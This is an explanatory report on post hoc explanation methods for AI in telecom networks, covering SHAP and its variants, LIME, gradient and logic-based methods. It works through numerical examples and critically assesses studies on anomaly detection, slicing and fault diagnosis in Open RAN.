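# Post Hoc Explanations for AI-Driven Network Management: Methods, Evidence and Readiness for Telecom Operators

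## What does AI decide in a telecom network, and what is a post hoc explanation?

A mobile network has two main parts. The core connects calls and data sessions to other networks and the internet. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations that phones and other devices connect to. Each base station serves one or more cells, the areas its antennas cover. The operator, the company that runs the network, monitors it through key performance indicators (KPIs) such as throughput, latency and the amount of data waiting in a buffer.

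Engineers have long set a telecom network's parameters by hand or with fixed rules. Operators now give part of that work to machine learning models. Many of these are neural networks, which compute their outputs using thousands or millions of learned weights, and inspecting the weights does not show an engineer why the model produced a particular output. A post hoc explanation is an attempt to give the reasons afterwards, using a separate procedure that examines the trained model without changing it. What the explanation has to contain depends on what the model decides, and two kinds of task cover much of the field.

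### Dividing radio resources among slices

A network slice is a share of a network's resources reserved for one kind of service, with its own performance targets. An operator might run one slice for video and browsing, one for large numbers of sensors, and one for services that cannot tolerate delay. All of them use the same radio spectrum, which the base station allocates in small units called physical resource blocks, so giving more blocks to one slice leaves fewer for the others.

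In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) study a model that makes this division. For each of three slices, the model sets the number of resource blocks and picks one of three scheduling rules, such as serving the slice's devices in turn. Its input is ten measurements of each of three KPIs (bitrate, packets sent and downlink buffer size) per slice, or ninety numbers in all. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data, reduces these to nine before the decision-making part of the model receives them.

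That decision-making part is a reinforcement-learning agent, a model that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in a given network state. At each step the agent receives the state, selects an action according to its current policy, and gets a reward, and the network moves to a new state. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

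Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 0 the agent favours quick gains, with γ near 1 long-term ones. In the slicing case the reward at each step is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × (average bitrate, broadband slice) + w₂ × (average packets sent, sensor slice) + w₃ × (average buffer size, low-delay slice)

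The first two weights are positive, and the third is negative because a full buffer means that data is waiting. Fiandrino and colleagues compare an agent whose weights favour the broadband slice with one whose weights favour the low-delay slice. The same network state can therefore lead to two different divisions, and each may be right given its weights. An engineer who disagrees with an agent's division may in fact disagree with the choice of weights.

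Supervised learning needs examples labelled with the right answer. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, needs no label for the best action in every network state and can account for delayed effects, as Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*. Those delayed effects also make the agent harder to explain. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* that an explanation may have to cover the policy's long-term behaviour and the influence of earlier actions, as well as the link between one state and one action.

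### Flagging a failing cell

Anomaly detection searches for measurements that depart from normal behaviour. One example is a sleeping cell, which doesn't serve users properly but reports no failure to the management system. Ericsson's product page *AirHop Auptim RAN Anomaly Detection rApp* lists sleeping cells among the software's targets, along with outages, interference and traffic surges. The operations team receives one alarm for each anomaly, showing its class and duration.

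A typical detector learns the usual pattern of a cell's KPIs and scores how far new measurements lie from it. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. These detectors mostly learn without labelled faults, and *Landing AI on Networks* (Rossi and Zhang, 2022) explains why from the viewpoint of the vendor Huawei. Networks aim for 99.999 percent availability, so there are few failures to learn from. Conditions also differ between networks, and labelling a fault takes skilled staff hours and cannot be crowdsourced.

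The drawback is that the detector learns what is unusual, which is not always what is broken. A concert, for example, can fill a cell in minutes without any fault in the network. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ITU Kaleidoscope*, a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, an anomaly need not be a degradation that calls for action, and a separate diagnosis step has to connect it to a likely cause.

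Unusual traffic that may indicate an attack is handled in a similar way, usually in a security operations centre. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), detection systems generate alerts from raw data, and other software then filters, ranks and groups the alerts so that a person investigates only some of them.

Rossi and Zhang separate the two task families, anomaly detection and resource allocation, by how their output is used. Anomaly detection can run in open loop, where it adds to what people know about the network and leaves the action to someone else. Resource allocation runs in closed loop, where the output is itself the action. A bad allocation can therefore slow down a slice's users before any engineer has looked at it, while a false alarm wastes an engineer's time.

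### Open RAN and its time budgets

How long an engineer has to examine an AI decision depends on where the software runs. In Open RAN, operators build the radio access network (RAN) from different suppliers' parts, connected through published interfaces, instead of using one vendor's closed base station. The O-RAN Alliance, which five operators founded in 2018, writes the specifications. Its design includes a dedicated host for AI, the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), in two versions. The non-real-time RIC runs control applications called rApps, and the near-real-time RIC runs xApps.

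| Where the software runs | Time budget | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time RIC (rApps) | More than 1 second | A load-balancing policy for many cells |
| Near-real-time RIC (xApps) | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | The cell to which one phone should move; resource blocks per slice |
| The radio node itself | Under 10 milliseconds | The device to serve in the next time slot |

Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how the layers work together in *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, using the example of a large antenna array that the operator wants to run on less energy. An rApp determines how far the array can shrink while still meeting service targets, and the non-real-time RIC sends these limits down as a policy. An xApp then uses current radio measurements to select a configuration within the limits and requests the change. The operator can judge the savings from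 later measurements of energy and service quality. To find out why the antennas switched off at a given moment, an engineer may therefore need explanations of both applications, which may come from different suppliers.

The radio node, rather than either controller, makes the fastest decisions because it does its own scheduling slot by slot. Researchers have proposed dApps, third-party applications that run inside the node, but these were still outside the O-RAN standard in 2026. Vendors are already putting AI in the node. Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale commercial trials with the US operator T-Mobile of a scheduler that uses a neural network to predict radio conditions in real time. The company reports up to 15 percent more downlink throughput than with older rule-based methods.

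*SoK* (2026), a study of decision software in network control loops, notes that data collection, communication and execution have to fit within the same time budget as the model's calculation. A method that needs several seconds to explain one output cannot finish inside an xApp's loop, so it has to run afterwards.

No engineer can approve a decision that takes effect within a second. Rossi and Zhang accept this and propose that AI replace people in the fast loop, while people stay in a slow loop, where explanations help them supervise. A slow loop makes human review possible but does not guarantee it. Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*, a copy of the two companies' release, describes an rApp that reshapes antenna coverage around the clock as "fully autonomous" and already in the field. Ericsson also offers an rApp that changes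 cell parameters once a week, which would give an engineer days to check each proposal, but the company advertises the process as fully automatic.

### Who sees which output

The people who might do the checking mostly work in or around a network operations centre (NOC), where a team monitors the network around the clock. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) traces the idea to a control centre that AT&T opened in New York in 1962, where staff watched large status boards. Software later took over routine monitoring with threshold alarms, but people still diagnosed anything unusual.

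A modern NOC divides that work by level of expertise. In the structure that Telecom Infra Project's *Network as a Service (NaaS) PlayBook*, an industry guide, describes, surveillance staff see alarms first. They set aside alarms caused by planned work, combine related ones, open a trouble ticket and assign a severity. Tier 1 engineers then try to fix the fault remotely. They pass faults they can't fix to tier 2 specialists, who escalate to the equipment vendor if necessary. A separate performance team handles networks that are running but performing poorly, often together with the engineers who tune the radio settings.

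Outputs from the two task families reach different teams in this organisation. An anomaly detector's output joins the surveillance queue as another alarm, and the engineer there has to decide quickly whether it deserves a ticket. A tier 2 specialist who receives the ticket has more time and wants to know the cause. The slicing agent produces no tickets, and it makes decisions too fast for anyone to read them individually. The performance team sees their effects later as a drifting KPI, by which time the agent may have acted thousands of times. That team needs to understand a pattern of behaviour, so an explanation suited to the alarm queue is of little use to it.

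### What makes an explanation post hoc

Some models need no separate explanation. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, and an engineer can follow the branches from the measurements to the output. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Xiao and colleagues class both as interpretable by design, unlike deep neural networks, which require post hoc methods.

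Operators can sometimes use trees instead of models that need post hoc explanations. Fiandrino and colleagues report that trees do well at setting base-station parameters from historical data, but they see reinforcement-learning agents as the better choice on shorter timescales, where the controller has to keep adapting to live measurements. With an agent, the operator gets a model that may perform better, but the explanation may be wrong because it comes from a separate procedure from the one that makes the decision. Even a tree that is open to inspection doesn't help an engineer with two minutes to spare if it has thousands of branches.

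Post hoc explanations can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, such as last night's alarm for one cell, and is the kind an engineer handling alarms needs. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for instance by ranking the KPIs that matter most across a month of alarms. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers often report only a global ranking, and argues that such a ranking often cannot show why a specific cell or time period underperforms.

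The methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. Model-agnostic methods need only its inputs and outputs. Many of them change the inputs, record how the outputs change, and infer which inputs mattered. The best known is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to estimate each input's share of an output. Another model-agnostic method is to train a surrogate model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the complex model, and then interpret the surrogate. Model-specific methods use the inside of the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, traces an output back through the neurons of a network. Other model-specific methods examine attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly some neural networks pass on each input. An operator's options depend partly on its contracts, because a vendor may sell a model without giving access to its weights, which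 leaves only model-agnostic methods.

### Three people who need different things

The developer who builds or maintains the model wants to find its defects. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, selecting input features and improving training data among the uses of explanations at this stage. A developer has the training to read raw scores and can spend a day comparing hundreds of explanations. Discovering that an anomaly detector relies on a faulty counter is valuable even weeks after the alarms.

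The engineer must accept or overrule a single decision. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an AI system reroutes traffic through a path that looks congested. The reroute may be based on something the engineer missed, or it may be a mistake, and the explanation should help the engineer tell which. The explanation has to arrive while the decision can still be changed, and it should use terms the engineer can act on, such as a handover setting or a slice's share of resource blocks.

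An auditor tries to reconstruct what happened later, perhaps after an outage or a customer's complaint. Fraud detection at banks is a close parallel. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) examines a system that must score and explain each transaction within 200 milliseconds. Its analysts want readable features so that they can override the system when it wrongly blocks a transaction, while compliance officers want tamper-evident logs so that they can reconstruct the reasoning behind any single decision. In a telecom network, the log would need to include the inputs, the action and the exact model version. Chih-Lin I and colleagues observe that an operator with several suppliers has to verify which version a radio node is using after an update or a rollback. An explanation computed later from the wrong version would mislead the auditor.

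These are roles more than job titles. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people took the viewpoint of other roles at different times. A tier 2 specialist who suspects a problem with the model is temporarily doing a developer's work.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a detector raises an alarm for a cell beside a stadium. A feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the output, ranks a sudden fall in connected users highest. Faithfulness is the degree to which such an explanation reflects what actually determined the output. Xiao and colleagues describe a common test, which is to mask or distort the highest-ranked input and see whether the model's output changes accordingly. If the detector would have raised the same alarm without the fall in users, the attribution is suspect.

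An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model is wrong about the network. If the cell is working and the crowd has gone home after the match, the alarm is false, but the explanation can still be faithful. An engineer who knows the fixture list could use it to dismiss the alarm. Checking whether the model is right takes evidence from outside the model, such as a technician's visit or later measurements. For an automated action, *SoK* warns against treating the network's acknowledgement of a command as enough, since only a check of the outcome shows whether service improved.

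A product called an "explainer" can explain a fault in the network without explaining a model's output. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, ETSI* reports that the US operator Verizon plans to test and deploy Ericsson's Cell Anomaly Detector and Root Cause Explainer. According to Ericsson, the explainer uses AI to identify the root causes of the issues that the detector finds. A correct diagnosis would help an engineer understand the network, but it would not show which inputs led the detector to raise the alarm. The diagnosis is also a model output, so it may itself need explaining.

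The remaining question is whether the person decides better with the explanation than without it, and a masking test or site visit is not enough to answer it. Testing this means giving engineers a mixture of right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and counting how often they accept the right ones and overrule the wrong ones. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) points to studies in which explanations that did not fit the reader led people to rely on AI inappropriately, even though the underlying evidence was technically correct. At the stadium, an engineer might take a chart of contributing KPIs as proof that the cell has failed and send out a technician unnecessarily. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* asks researchers to state whom an explanation is for, what decision it supports and how they checked its fidelity. These details would at least show which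 of these questions an experiment can answer.

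## How does feature attribution explain an alarm or a prediction?

Feature attribution divides the detector score that triggered an alarm among the cell's KPIs. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing winnings among players who cooperate in a game. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and its output as the winnings.

### Dividing a score between two inputs

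Suppose a detector has only two inputs, queue length Q and packet loss P, and scores a cell between 0 and 1. Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in the set S have tonight's values and the others have ordinary values. The figures below are invented.

| Inputs with tonight's values | Average score v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Q only | 0.40 |
| P only | 0.20 |
| Q and P | 0.90 |

Tonight's measurements raise the score by 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. Q's part in that rise depends on the order in which the inputs enter. If Q enters first, it adds 0.30. If it enters after P, it adds 0.70. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

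Q: ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50

P: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30

The two values add up to exactly 0.80. For a model with d inputs, the value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With only two inputs, this share is always ½. The second bracket is what input i adds to S.

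These attributions don't show whether either input would have set off the alarm alone, which an engineer might want to know. On their own, Q and P raise the score by 0.30 and 0.10. The other 0.40 appears only when both are high, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them, giving Q 0.50 and P 0.30. If the alarm threshold were 0.50, neither input would have set off the alarm alone.

A model with two inputs can't run on just one, so the software has to fill in the missing value. *XAInomaly* (Basaran and Dressler, 2025) does this the standard way, by drawing the missing values from a background set of other measurements, running the model on each combination and averaging the outputs. The attributions therefore depend on the background. A queue that is long compared with quiet nights may be normal compared with match days, and the same alarm would then get different scores.

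### Shortcuts for larger models

An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of inputs, and each added input doubles the number of sets. Two inputs give 4 sets, 20 give just over a million, and 223 give a 68-digit number. Each set also needs a model run for every background measurement. Time series add more inputs, because a KPI measured ten times counts as ten. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) criticises earlier work for relying on classical SHAP, which it considers poorly suited to complex traffic data with many variables.

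KernelSHAP reduces the work by running the model on a sample of the sets and fitting a linear model to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Each z is 1 if the input has its real value and 0 if the software has filled it in. The fitted φ values are the attributions. The fit must match the baseline and the full output exactly, and among the remaining sets of inputs it gives most weight to the very small and very large ones. In the example, φ₀ must be 0.10 and the other two values must add up to 0.80. Matching the Q-only case exactly would require 0.30 for Q, and matching the P-only case would require 0.10 for P. Together these fall 0.40 short of 0.80. The best fit adds half of the shortfall to each, which again gives 0.50 for Q and 0.30 for P. With many inputs, the software uses only a sample of the sets, so the attributions are estimates that vary with the sample.

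KernelSHAP works on any model, but it is slow. Roshan and Zafar (2021) found in *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model* that its running time grows with the size of the background set, and warned that a dataset with many features may take several hours.

TreeSHAP is much faster but works only on decision trees and models that combine many of them. A tree's output depends only on the tests along one path from top to bottom. TreeSHAP uses this structure to calculate the Shapley values exactly, without running the model once for every set of features.

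LIME is an alternative to the Shapley rule that creates variations of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. In the two-input example, suppose LIME counted only the full case and the two cases with one input missing. The simple model would then assign 0.70 to Q and 0.50 to P, which are the drops in the score when each input is removed. These total 1.20, more than the full rise of 0.80. LIME's scores describe how the model behaves near one case, and they depend on how close the user requires the variations to be.

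Gradient-based methods measure the slope of the output with respect to each input, which is how much the output would change if that input moved slightly. A single backward pass through a neural network gives the slope for every input, so the methods are fast, but they need access to the model's weights. The slope can also mislead. If the anomaly score has already reached its maximum, a slightly longer queue doesn't raise it, so the queue's slope is zero even though the queue caused the high score. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slopes along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

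These methods can disagree about the same alarm, and so can methods that use formal logic. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares the logic-based methods with statistical attribution. SHAP works on any numerical output, including that of a reinforcement-learning agent. Some systems pass SHAP values to a language model that turns them into text.

### Explaining an autoencoder's reconstruction error

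Many anomaly detectors are autoencoders. One half of the network compresses the inputs x into a shorter summary, and the other half tries to rebuild them from it, giving x̂. After training mostly on normal traffic, the network rebuilds normal measurements well and unusual ones badly. The alarm score is the reconstruction error:

RE(x) = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (x_d − x̂_d)²

Roshan and Zafar warn against explaining an alarm by the largest term in the sum, because a large error on one input may come from abnormal behaviour in another. All the rebuilt values come from the same summary, so an extreme queue length can distort the reconstruction of a normal packet loss. SHAP treats the total error as the output to explain, rather than reading the terms separately. v(S) is then the average reconstruction error when only the inputs in S have their real values.

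Roshan and Zafar used KernelSHAP to explain an autoencoder's errors on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of computer-network traffic with simulated attacks. They trained the autoencoder on 150,000 normal records with 78 features each and used 200 normal records as the background for KernelSHAP. The baseline error was 0.025. One attack record had an error of 0.731, and its SHAP values showed which features had pushed the error up. A normal record had an error of 0.01, below the baseline, so its SHAP values added up to a small negative number.

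To test the attributions, they trained a new autoencoder on only the 30 features with the highest SHAP values. Accuracy rose from 76 to 94 percent, and the precision of the alarms rose from 0.55 to 0.83. The gain may be overstated, because the only attacks in the experiment were 40,000 denial-of-service records in the test data, and the samples used to choose the features seem to come from the same traffic. The result suggests that SHAP found features useful for detecting that attack, but it doesn't show that each explanation was faithful.

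### Speeding up SHAP for Open RAN

XAInomaly applies the same idea to mobile traffic and is meant to be fast enough for the near-real-time RIC. Its detector is a small autoencoder with 20 inputs. Training penalizes sharp changes in the autoencoder's summary of the inputs when the inputs change only slightly, and uses a few labelled anomalies to help separate normal from abnormal cases. The data are 10,000 public samples from the O-RAN Software Community, covering phones in cars, on trains, carried on foot and standing still. The samples include signal strength, signal quality, resource-block use and throughput, and about a quarter are anomalies.

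The explanation method, fastSHAP-C, builds on an existing technique called fastSHAP. It trains a second neural network to predict the SHAP values directly. In each training step, the software picks a measurement and a random set S, then adjusts the second network to reduce this error:

L = ( v(S) − v(none) − sum of predicted values for the inputs in S )²

The predicted values for any set of features should add up to the rise in score that the set produces. Most of the computation happens during training, before the first alarm. After that, explaining a new measurement takes one pass through the second network.

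Basaran and Dressler measured the time and processor use for one hour and six hours of profiling on two servers. The figures below compare ordinary SHAP with fastSHAP-C on the same detector.

| Server and profiling period | Ordinary SHAP | fastSHAP-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard server, 1 hour | 10.13 s, 21.3% of processor | 5.79 s, 9.65% |
| Standard server, 6 hours | 37.25 s, 27.1% | 11.21 s, 18.8% |
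| High-performance server, 1 hour | 8.21 s, 4.43% | 3.50 s, 3.4% |
| High-performance server, 6 hours | 29.18 s, 8.7% | 8.23 s, 5.9% |

The new method cut average processor use by 23 to 55 percent and running time by 43 to 72 percent, while memory use hardly changed. The paper's headline figure, a 34 percent faster runtime than competitors, is less informative because it compares fastSHAP-C on the new detector with fastSHAP-C on the team's older, larger one. In another comparison, KernelSHAP took 320 seconds against 22, but the paper doesn't state which detector KernelSHAP was explaining. None of the figures gives the time for a single alarm, so they don't show that an explanation fits within an xApp's one-second limit.

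The explanations seem sensible, although no engineers took part in the evaluation. The serving cell's signal strength had the most influence, and weak signals pushed the score towards an anomaly. Strong signals from neighbouring cells sometimes pushed it back towards normal, since the network could hand the phone over. Basaran and Dressler also removed the highest-ranked inputs to see how fast the detector's accuracy fell, and then restored them in order of rank. Accuracy recovered faster with fastSHAP-C's ranking than with KernelSHAP's. FastSHAP-C, KernelSHAP and fastSHAP agreed on the most important input in more than 80 percent of cases. However, one of the reported averages lies outside its confidence interval, so the claim of a statistically significant improvement needs rechecking.

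The paper acknowledges that the second network may misjudge attributions on highly unusual measurements, and it recommends the slower KernelSHAP for particularly suspicious samples. This weakness matters more than the paper suggests, because unusual measurements are the ones that set off alarms. An operator would want to know the error rate on alarms alone, since an average over all traffic could hide it.

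The design also sends a confidence score to another xApp, which uses it when deciding whether to move a phone to a different cell. The score measures the gap between the detector's output and the sum of the SHAP values. A small gap means only that the attributions add up to roughly the detector's output, so it is no reason to trust the alarm and move the phone.

### Diagnosing slice violations and slow cells

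Other researchers have used attribution to look for the causes of service failures. A service-level agreement (SLA) sets out the performance an operator has promised a customer, such as the maximum delay on a slice. *Explainability Methods for Identifying Root-Cause of SLA Violation Prediction in 5G Network* (Terra, Inam and colleagues, 2020) applies several local and global attribution methods to a model that predicts SLA violations in a 5G slicing setup, and compares which features each method ranks highest.

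They then checked the global rankings with Causal Dataframe, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one variable while holding others constant. This is a better test than judging whether a ranking looks plausible, because it uses evidence from outside the model, but it still depends on the data including the variables that matter. *TEFL* (2022), a paper on allocating resources to slices, cites what appears to be this study as finding that SHAP was best at identifying the actual cause of a violation.

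Terra's later doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Telecommunications* (2026), is more cautious. It concludes that the attributions "do not provide actionable insight" for resolving the underlying problem, and turns to counterfactual explanations instead. Terra is also a researcher at Ericsson, and says the company selected one of his methods for a product, but names neither the method nor the product (*Successful PhD Defence*, 2026, an interview from TECOSA, a research centre at KTH in Stockholm). Attribution is still used for SLA decisions. *TriSLA* (2026) describes how it can show which network measurements count for or against accepting a new service request.

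The Portuguese company Celfinet tested attribution on a live network. In *Unraveling the root causes of faults in mobile communications*, Cilínio, Pereira and colleagues (2024) collected hourly data on 223 indicators from 51 4G cells over 28 days. The operator defined a fault as an average download speed per user below 7 megabits per second, which applied to 7,455 of the 32,186 samples.

The team trained four models to recognise these faults. Two, LightGBM and XGBoost, combine many decision trees and need a post hoc method to explain their predictions. The other two, logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), are interpretable by design. Logistic regression is a kind of linear model, and the EBM learns a separate curve for each indicator and adds up the results. The team scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged faults that were real with the share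 of real faults that the model flagged. LightGBM reached 0.88, XGBoost 0.86, the EBM 0.84 and logistic regression 0.75.

Cilínio and colleagues then grouped the faults by their attributions, on the idea that faults with similar attributions may share a cause. For LightGBM, TreeSHAP gave each sample 223 values, while the EBM supplied its contributions directly. Software reduced each sample's values to a point on a two-dimensional map and grouped nearby points. LightGBM with TreeSHAP produced four groups of faults.

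| Share of faults | Typical measurements | Diagnosis | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.48% | Poor channel quality, very few active users | Radio conditions | Analyse base-station traces and do drive tests |
| 26.37% | Many users, high resource-block use | Capacity | Nothing yet; add cells or carriers if radio conditions worsen |
| 22.76% | High resource-block use, many handover faults | Capacity and mobility | Nothing yet; adjust handover settings if radio conditions worsen |
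| 13.23% | Poor channel quality, slow but robust transmission modes | Radio conditions | Adjust antenna tilt and direction |

TreeSHAP produced clearer groups than the EBM. Its silhouette score was 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the EBM, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rises as groups become tighter and further apart. Some of the EBM's groups consisted entirely of wrong predictions. The team concluded that the more complex model with a post hoc explanation was the better choice.

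The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The team changed the model and the explanation method at the same time, so either could account for the difference between 0.55 and 0.31. A high silhouette score also does not measure whether the faults in a group have the same physical cause. The team preferred SHAP to LIME on theoretical grounds and never ran LIME on the data. The EBM, whose contributions need no separate explanation, scored only 0.04 lower on F1, which some operators might accept.

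The check on the diagnoses was limited too. Engineers from a NOC validated some of the results by hand, but the paper doesn't report how many or how often they agreed. The team couldn't run a large real-time test because access to the network was restricted. After TreeSHAP sorted the faults into groups, people had to work out what each group meant by examining six kinds of measurement, chosen using the engineers' expertise.

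### Why a high score is not a root cause

For the largest of Celfinet's groups, the suggested response is to analyse traces and drive around taking measurements. The engineers had learned from the attributions what these faults had in common and where to look, but they still had to find the cause.

SHAP changes the model's inputs and records the resulting outputs, without changing anything in the network. In XAInomaly, weak signal strength might receive the highest score because an antenna has failed, a new building blocks the signal, or the phone is at the edge of the cell. The detector would receive similar numbers in all three cases and the attribution could be identical, but only the failed antenna needs a technician. If the real cause is a damaged cable that no KPI measures, it can't appear in the ranking, and the KPIs it affects receive the score instead.

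Roshan and Zafar blur the distinction between explaining the model and explaining the network when they describe features with large Shapley values as the cause of anomalous behaviour. The values measure how much each feature contributes to the autoencoder's high error. They don't establish whether those features caused the attack traffic to look as it did.

Related KPIs add another difficulty. *Causal Explanations for Performance in Radio*, which applies SHAP to radio networks, notes that network variables influence one another in many ways and that SHAP values are hard to interpret causally. One reason is that SHAP can fill in a missing input in two ways. Marginal SHAP draws it at random from the background data, which can create combinations that could never occur in practice, such as a full queue with no traffic. Conditional SHAP draws it only from cases that match the known inputs.

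The choice can change the explanation completely. Imagine a second detector that ignores packet loss and looks only at the queue, so that v(none) = 0.10 and v(Q) = v(both) = 0.90. Marginal SHAP gives Q the full 0.80 and P nothing. But packet loss tends to be high when queues are long. If past cases with tonight's packet loss had an average score of 0.70, conditional SHAP sets v(P) to 0.70 and calculates:

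P: ½ × (0.70 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.30

Q then receives 0.50. These are the same values as in the first example, where the detector used both inputs. An engineer can't tell from these values whether the detector used packet loss or whether packet loss only accompanied a long queue. Fixing the cause of the loss wouldn't change the second detector's alarm unless the queue also became shorter.

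Timing could help separate causes from consequences, because a cause has to come first. Hourly data like Celfinet's can't show whether the queue grew before or after packets were lost. *Causal Intervention Sequence Analysis for Fault Tracking in Radio Access Networks* (2025) therefore proposes searching for root causes in data recorded by the second or millisecond, before a problem shows up in the usual 15-minute averages. People can't label that much data by hand, so the method has to run automatically, and engineers would have few confirmed faults to check it against.

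## How far can attribution scores be trusted?

Marginal SHAP fills in absent inputs from all the background data, while conditional SHAP uses only matching cases. Choosing one over the other can change which KPI an alarm is attributed to. Their scores differ most when KPIs are correlated, as many are in a telecom network.

### Two KPIs that always move together

Suppose that two KPIs, A and B, always have the same value. Their average is 4, and tonight both are at 10. The model outputs the value of A and ignores B. Tonight's output is therefore 10, which is 6 above average, and the attribution scores divide that 6 between A and B.

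| Inputs with tonight's values | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 4 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

The columns differ only in the third row. Marginal SHAP holds B at 10 and draws A at random, so the output averages 4. Conditional SHAP uses only cases in which B is 10, and in all of those A is 10 too. Averaging over the two possible orders, as the Shapley rule requires, gives:

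Marginal: A = ½ × (10 − 4) + ½ × (10 − 4) = 6, B = ½ × (4 − 4) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 0

Conditional: A = ½ × (10 − 4) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 3, B = ½ × (10 − 4) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 3

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The marginal scores measure how far the model's output moves when one input changes and the other is held fixed. The conditional scores measure how much knowing a KPI's value helps predict the model's output, and here A and B are equally informative.

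Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the use. Their co-authors Lundberg and Lee created SHAP. For a linear model, the paper shows that the marginal score of input i is its weight times its difference from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). That gives 1 × (10 − 4) = 6 for A and 0 × (10 − 4) = 0 for B.

They tested both versions on loan applications. After training a linear model to predict defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because the marginal formula already ranks a linear model's inputs by how much resetting them changes the output. In a second test, they simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained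 a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

A developer who suspects that a detector relies on a faulty counter therefore needs the marginal version. An engineer looking for KPIs to investigate may prefer the conditional version, because it can give credit to a KPI that the model ignored but that could be closer to the fault.

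Each version has a drawback. Marginal SHAP creates impossible combinations, such as A at 4 with B at 10. These do no harm in this example, but a neural network that was not trained on such combinations may produce almost any output for them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes this problem and the main argument for marginal SHAP, which is that an input the model never uses always gets a score of zero.

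Conditional SHAP has to estimate likely values for the missing KPIs given the known ones, and few past cases may match those known values. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict SHAP values directly, as fastSHAP-C does. On average, the network's top input matched KernelSHAP's 80 percent of the time for marginal SHAP and 63 percent of the time for conditional SHAP.

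Some software sets absent inputs to a fixed value instead. If that value were zero, A would get 10 and B would get 0, because the baseline output drops from 4 to 0. Zero is a poor substitute for a missing input when the KPI is throughput, because zero throughput means an outage.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They note that marginal and conditional scores agree in general only when the inputs are independent. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

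### What a minimal logical explanation guarantees

Logic-based methods look for a set of inputs that is enough to determine the model's output, rather than computing averages. As long as those inputs keep their current values, the output stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal if this guarantee would no longer hold after removing any one of its inputs.

VoTE-XAI is a logic-based method for models that combine many decision trees. It starts with the full set of inputs and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it checks whole ranges of values at once to see whether the output could change. If so, the input goes back in.

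The guarantee covers only the model's behaviour, so a false alarm has a minimal explanation as rigorous as that of a real attack. The explanation also doesn't show how much each input matters, and one alarm may have several explanations. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when either A or B exceeds 8, and both are 10. Then "A is 10" and "B is 10" are each complete explanations. An engineer who saw only the first might lower A and be surprised that the alarm stayed on.

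Correlated KPIs can also make the logical method's explanations longer than an engineer needs, because the method, like marginal SHAP, allows for combinations of values that never occur. For example, suppose a detector raises an alarm when A + B exceeds 15, and both are at 10. The minimal explanation has to include both because B could in theory be zero, even though B always equals A in practice and A alone would be enough.

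### SHAP and VoTE-XAI on 5G intrusion alerts

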